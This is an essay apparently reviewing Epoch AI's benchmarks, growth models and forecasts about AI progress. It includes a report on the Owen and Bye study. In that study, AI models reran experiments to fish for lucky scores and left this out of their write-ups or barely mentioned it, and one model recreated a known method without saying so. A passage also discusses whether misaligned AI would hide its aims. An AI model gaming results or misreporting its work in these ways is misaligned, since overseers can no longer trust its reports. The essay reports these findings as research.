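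Emberson and Jack Edwards used the index to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. They found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI's page *Luke Emberson*. This implies the frontier was rising by about two points a month, so Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 was equal to roughly one month of progress.

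Ho and his co-authors also used the scores to re-estimate algorithmic progress. They found that the compute needed for a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to a factor of 50. The estimate depends on how much ability rises with compute alone, which they could measure only in three generations of Meta's Llama models. The first two implied a factor of 4 or 5 a year and the third implied 20, for reasons they could not explain. The estimate also depends on which models are tracked. The most capable models gave the sixfold figure, while the models that performed best for their compute, whatever their size, gave a factor of nine. These ranges are so wide that the 2024 estimate of 2.8 fits easily within them.

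The same data suggest that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024. However, when the group tested its method on simulated data with no acceleration, the method wrongly detected one 38% of the time.

### The price of a given performance

In September 2026, Emberson and David Roodman published *The plunging price of thought*, which tracks the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this cost has fallen by about 47% every quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, faster than the prices of electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell.

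An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. It compared prices per token, which can mislead because reasoning models generate many more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running whole benchmarks and found that it fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. This gives the new figure some support, but the study is not fully independent, since it used Epoch's data and one of its authors, Neil Thompson, advises Epoch.

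A 13-fold fall in price does not mean that algorithms improve 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers lower prices too.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

Epoch announced FrontierMath, its best-known benchmark, in November 2024. Elliot Glazer was its lead mathematician, and more than 60 outside mathematicians contributed problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. The answer is often a large integer or a complicated expression, so a computer can check it and guessing almost never works.

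Experts vetted the problems but missed many errors. Epoch first estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, but in June 2026 it released a new version that fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the total. Scores from before that date are therefore less reliable than they seemed.

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch revised its FrontierMath paper to thank OpenAI for its support, which Epoch had not publicly mentioned before. In January 2025, the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the funding and said that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about it. Most of them had believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

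Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to all the statements and solutions, except that it would get only the statements for a 50-problem holdout set, which Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems but needed OpenAI's permission to show them to others.

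Besiroglu admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said the contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics told him to get that in writing. One contributor doubted that a written promise would help, since outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it.

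Other critics worried about how a lab could use the scores, rather than whether it trained on the problems. A lab that can run a hard test whenever it likes can use the results to choose between training methods, and so make faster progress. Some contributors might have refused to help with that, particularly if they had joined because they worried about AI. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

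The secrecy is harder to defend than the funding. Epoch has said that the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them. It has since been more open, and disclosed at the start of *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* that xAI, the company behind Grok, commissioned the work.

There is little sign that OpenAI's access inflated its scores. If its models had memorized solutions, they should do worse on the problems whose solutions Epoch had withheld. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares scores on the two sets of problems. On the main set, Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, a smaller and harder set, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Neither difference is statistically significant. The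 comparison does not settle the other complaint, because using the benchmark to choose training methods would raise both scores.

When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38% on the original version. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected version (98%), and called the tier saturated. Epoch had originally withheld 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems from OpenAI, so memorization cannot explain a score that high.

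### Burnham on what the tests show

Burnham writes about what a score means, and he often states his expectations in advance. He wrote Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* shortly before the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. In it, he gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve three of the six problems, but only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or problem 6, normally the hardest, or find a truly creative solution.

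Experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five IMO problems, including problem 3. In Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Burnham attributed this largely to luck. The US team's coach had rated problem 3 at only 25 on his difficulty scale, and a year earlier Google's specialized system AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. Neither model solved problem 6, which was rated 50. Burnham was probably right that problem 3 was a poor test of creativity. But before the contest he had written that solving either problem 3 or problem 6 would be at least a leap forward in writing proofs, and afterwards he saw mainly a gain in reliability.

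Stronger evidence came within a year. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem, and that in July a mathematician using Claude Fable 5 presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions.

Burnham's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, October 2025) estimates how much of FrontierMath existing models could solve. GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 in a single run, and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Burnham then gave the model 100 more tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. Across all models and runs, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. He guessed that repeating the runs indefinitely would not raise this above 70%.

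His estimate assumed that at most 10% of the problems had errors. The true figure was about four times higher, and a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer, so some of the problems that seemed out of reach may have been faulty. The essay also repeated an Epoch projection that a model would score 70% in the first half of 2026, which Burnham found believable. GPT-5.4 Pro set a record with 50%, but Epoch then replaced the problem set in June, so the projection is hard to judge. If the projected date was too early, it was not early by much, given what happened to Tier 4 in September.

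By May 2026 Burnham had concluded that the usual kind of reasoning benchmark was finished. He wrote that test designers would have to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only format, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who outperform the models.

### Unsolved problems as a test

FrontierMath Erdős, which Burnham and Tom Adamczewski introduced in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), does without the last of these. It consists of 68 conjectures associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsettled as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloging Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones. He picked only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

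The benchmark is partly a response to companies publicizing their mathematical successes while rarely saying how many problems they tried, how much they spent or how much humans helped. Every model gets the same problems, one attempt at each, $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that a computer can check every step.

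GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The four other models tested, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. One was a question Erdős raised in 1931 about how tightly whole numbers can be packed if no two groups of them may have the same sum. Astra showed that they can be packed more tightly than he had conjectured. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

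The same model scored 98% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős test within weeks. This is partly because the Tier 4 problems had already been solved by someone and the Erdős problems had not. The Erdős test also requires models to write their proofs in Lean, which can be far more work than finding them. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

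## Economic models, interviews and personal forecasts

Benchmarks measure what AI can do now. Epoch's researchers have built models to forecast when AI will do most human work and how that would affect the economy, but these models rest on much less data.

### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed the Direct Approach, a way to turn a scaling law into a forecast. The best-known earlier method, by Ajeya Cotra, compared AI training with six biological quantities, and its estimates of the compute needed spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu wanted a method that experiments could improve.

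Their premise is that if an expert cannot tell a model's text from a human's, even over a long passage, the model can do the work that the text represents. A judge could test this by reading one token at a time and asking whether a human or the model was more likely to write it. Each token shifts the odds slightly. The average shift, measured in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), equals the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss, E in the Chinchilla formula. If the gap is 0.002 nats per token and the judge starts with even odds, reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes ln(100)/0.002, or about 2,300 tokens.

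Unlike a person, that judge knows the exact probability of every token, so Barnett and Besiroglu account for human judges by dividing the evidence by a "slowdown" factor. A person ten times slower than the judge would need about 23,000 tokens.

The forecast reverses this calculation, starting from the length of text that has to pass as human. That length determines how small the gap must be, and the scaling law gives the compute needed to make it that small. Because the gap closes very slowly as compute grows, passing as human for ten times as much text takes about 3 million times as much compute with the original Chinchilla exponents. The corrected exponents, from the replication that Barnett and Besiroglu worked on a year later, reduce this to about 400,000 times.

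The answer is an upper bound because a model can do a job well without resembling a human. A Go program, for example, can beat every human player with moves that no human would make.

The premise is reasonable when the text is the work itself, as with a proof or a computer program, but weaker when the text only reports the work. A model might write a scientific paper that no reader could tell from a real one, yet have invented the data instead of doing the research. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge unlimited time and tools, so the judge could repeat the experiment, but then a low loss on text is little reason to think the model would pass. An average can also hide rare, serious mistakes, because a model that matches humans on nearly every token may still get a crucial step wrong, and a human judge may miss it.

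The inputs were rough too, because Barnett and Besiroglu got them by averaging Epoch staff's guesses about how long the text would have to be and how slow human judges are. The middle 70% of the resulting distributions ran from about 3,000 to 142,000 tokens for length, and from 10 to 290 for the slowdown. They had to adjust the forecast because it initially gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing transformative AI. They proposed measuring the slowdown by showing volunteers text one word at a time until the volunteers were 90% sure who had written it, but had not run the experiment.

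Barnett wrote in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that the method would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* later added trends in spending and algorithms to the method, and suggested that AI would have dramatic effects on science and growth within several decades. It came with a warning that its outputs did not represent the authors' overall views.

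### The case for explosive growth

World output grows by about 3% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, asked whether AI could raise that about tenfold. They define explosive growth as output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a single year. Their main argument goes as follows:

1. AI becomes able to do most or all of the work that people do.
2. Labor can then be accumulated like capital. A country can reinvest its output in machines but cannot buy more people, whereas it could buy more chips and run more AI workers.
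3. Doubling both workers and machines roughly doubles output, since one could build a copy of every factory and office.
4. Some of the new workers do research, which raises the output from any given set of inputs. Doubling the inputs therefore more than doubles output, and growth keeps accelerating.

Ideas get harder to find, which weakens the last step. In their model, output is Y = A × K^β, where K is everything that investment can increase, including AI workers, and A is productivity. Growth accelerates if β plus the return to research is greater than 1. One estimate from US data is that the return is about 0.32, so β would have to be above 0.68. The copying argument suggests β is close to 1.

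Growth could be explosive even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the computing for each AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year. If the brain does 10¹⁶ operations a second, the economy could not grow that fast, at least until chips got cheaper.

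They considered nine objections. A common one is that some tasks will stay human because of the law, customer preference or distrust of AI, and that these tasks will hold back everything else. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If a fraction f of tasks stays human, AI labor on the rest is unlimited and displaced workers move to the human tasks, output grows by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is a negative number and lower values mean worse bottlenecks between tasks. With f at 10% and ρ at −1, output rises 100-fold. With f at 25% and ρ at −2, which they considered pessimistic, it rises eightfold, which would still average 30% growth a year if it happened within eight years.

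Unlimited AI labor is a strong assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu pointed out that if AI added only nine times the existing amount of labor, even full automation could raise output at most tenfold.

They also addressed the objection that land and energy might run short. They replied that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that there is room for nearly a hundred times as much built-up land, so output could grow about 100-fold. They said this would permit explosive growth if the transition took 20 years or less. But a 100-fold rise spread evenly over 20 years is only 26% a year, so explosive growth would require uneven growth or a slightly faster transition.

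Given Erdil and Besiroglu's account, I find the hardest objection to dismiss is that automation could be slow if robots take decades longer than software. They thought a delay of 30 to 40 years was about the longest plausible. They added that automating the last tasks would remove the last bottlenecks, so a steady pace of automation would still produce a burst of growth at the end.

Erdil and Besiroglu judged five of the objections "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth: regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, unreliable AI and faulty statistics. They called the other four "very unlikely". If the five were independent and each had a 15% chance of being right, there would be a 56% chance that at least one was right. Erdil and Besiroglu argued that the objections were correlated, which makes the combined risk smaller.

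They concluded that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonable. In their introduction, they give about even odds that both widespread automation and explosive growth will happen by 2100. They do not try to show that automation this century is almost certain, although the two estimates together imply it if taken literally.

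### GATE

In March 2025, Epoch released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model of the world economy that anyone can run with their own assumptions. Epoch AI credits Erdil with starting the project, building the prototype and developing the main ideas. Besiroglu coordinated the project, Andrei Potlogea of the University of Edinburgh refined the economics, and Ho helped set the parameters. Sevilla worked on the engineering and writing, and Barnett worked on the writing and parameters.

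GATE models a feedback loop between investment in AI and economic output. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Some of this effective compute trains larger models, which can do more kinds of work, and the rest runs those models as digital workers. These workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

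With the default settings, the model's planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, and the economy grows by 23% in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) called that growth figure extremely unlikely to prove correct. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, the hosts were astonished by it.

GATE's results depend largely on three assumptions. The first is that enough compute can automate any task, without robots. The second is that the planner knows what the investment will bring. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so the prospect of automating their jobs justifies enormous spending in advance. The third is that unautomated tasks do not limit total output very much. With GATE's default ρ of −0.65, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies that unlimited AI labor on 30% of tasks would multiply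 the economy's effective labor by about 2.5, or by 1.7 if displaced workers could not move to other tasks.

Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the model's growth predictions by assuming that investors were unsure how much AI could automate, that developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, and that displaced workers never found other work. Growth in the model was still 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, and became explosive near full automation.

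*GATE* (2025), the technical paper, leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would speed up growth. It also leaves out shortages of training data, which could slow automation.

Investment is the easiest part of the forecast to check, and it was wrong by a huge margin. World spending on AI infrastructure in 2027 was expected to be perhaps $1 trillion. Potlogea and Ho took the gap between the forecast and expected spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but admitted that investors might see something missing from the model. The second explanation seems more likely, since the same assumptions produced a growth forecast they did not believe. The model is more useful for showing that partial automation could speed up growth a lot than for predicting when this would happen. Potlogea and Ho argued only against extreme confidence, such as putting the chance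 of 30% growth by 2100 below 1% or above 99%.

### Ordinary jobs or AI research?

GATE does not model a scenario that worries many people in AI safety, in which AI rapidly improves its own software before the wider economy changes much. Erdil and Barnett argued in the newsletter that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. Research and development has accounted for only about 20% of US labor productivity growth since 1988. Much of the rest came from firms buying more and better machines and copying each other's methods. The United States also spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on research, which roughly matches those shares.

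These figures are a good reason to doubt that most of the money is in research. They are a weaker reason to doubt that AI could speed up its own development, because AI research, unlike ordinary research, could produce better researchers. How much AI could speed it up depends on what limits AI research. Millions of AI researchers could make it much faster if it is short of good ideas and people to test them, but if it is short of chips for experiments, most of them would be waiting for chips.

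Labs use a lot of compute for experiments, and some innovations show their full benefit only in large models. Both facts are some evidence for the shortage of chips. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a related point about bottlenecks in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. If AI did 80% of the work a hundred times faster and the rest took as long as before, research as a whole would be less than five times faster.

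Ho and Whitfill asked how much a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, would speed up AI progress. They concluded that both sides of the debate rely on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to make progress. For instance, a lab could give similar research teams different amounts of compute and see how much the difference matters.

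### Owen's evidence on AI research

Owen has studied the question by interviewing researchers and by testing models. For Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, funded by Britain's AI Security Institute, he asked AI researchers about their work and which parts of it AI might take over. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and expected coding to be automated first. Some foresaw better assistants, and others autonomous agents. Most thought that AI able to solve existing engineering tests would speed up their field significantly. They disagreed widely about when AI would do all of a researcher's work.

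Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading labs and universities for *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye answered "not yet". They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours and asked them to invent a new post-training method. The target was the improvement human researchers had achieved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

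On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods. The figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for Sol's slower training and excluded improvements from repeated runs. Fable 5 achieved nothing. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described this in its reasoning as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned it only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention it at all. A person would have to check everything such a model reported, which removes much of the benefit of using it as a researcher.

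Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did not match its result either. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly recreating SDPO, though its output did not mention this. This complicates what the researchers told Owen in 2024, because the models had trouble both finding a new idea and implementing a known one. But this is a single task, and Owen and Bye expect models to improve quickly.

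AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measured a speed-up of this kind in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compared two models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. The task had a clear measure of success, which much research lacks.

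### AI in 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends current trends to the end of the decade. It argues that investment, chips, data and power can all keep growing until then. Its main forecasts are:

- The largest models will use 1,000 times as much training compute as the leading models of 2025, on hardware costing about $200 billion.
- If AI labs' revenue keeps tripling every year, it will exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.
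- AI will write complex scientific software from plain-language instructions and answer open-ended questions about biology experiments.
- Research that people can do at a desk will benefit most. AI is unlikely to have produced any approved drugs by 2030, because the drugs that regulators could approve by then are already in development.

The forecast 1,000-fold increase in compute, if measured from Grok 4, would mean a training run of 5×10²⁹ FLOP. That is more than twice the size that Epoch considered feasible by 2030 in its 2024 study of scaling limits.

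In mathematics the report was too cautious. It predicted that by 2030 AI would help mathematicians turn sketches of proofs into formal ones. It gave proving a substantive new theorem without help as an example of a task on which models had so far improved little with scale. Eight months later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. This does not contradict the report, which had called its forecasts a minimum and warned that abilities not yet tracked by benchmarks could arrive suddenly. But it does show that a minimum based on existing benchmarks is a poor guide to what will actually happen. The report does not forecast when AI will match skilled people at every mental task.

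### Personal timelines and views on risk

Erdil has long expected AI to progress more slowly than most forecasters in the field do. In a LessWrong debate in November 2023, he gave a median of 40 years until AI could do 99% of the jobs then done entirely remotely. Cotra said 13 years and Kokotajlo said four. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil put a full AI replacement for a remote worker at around 2045. The two questions are not identical, but his forecast date moved about 18 years earlier in a year and a half. Besiroglu, interviewed with him, was slightly more optimistic about the pace. Both forecasts came before the mathematical results of 2026.

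Erdil and Besiroglu wrote in 2023 that there was not enough evidence for a common assumption in AI safety that a misaligned AI would hide its aims and behave well until it was powerful enough to stop doing so. They thought badly aligned systems might fail early and visibly, which would give companies their own reasons to slow down.

In February 2026, Ho gave AI a set of his tasks at Epoch. It failed all of them, but he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye extended his test to more of the institute's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each with an average score of 65%.
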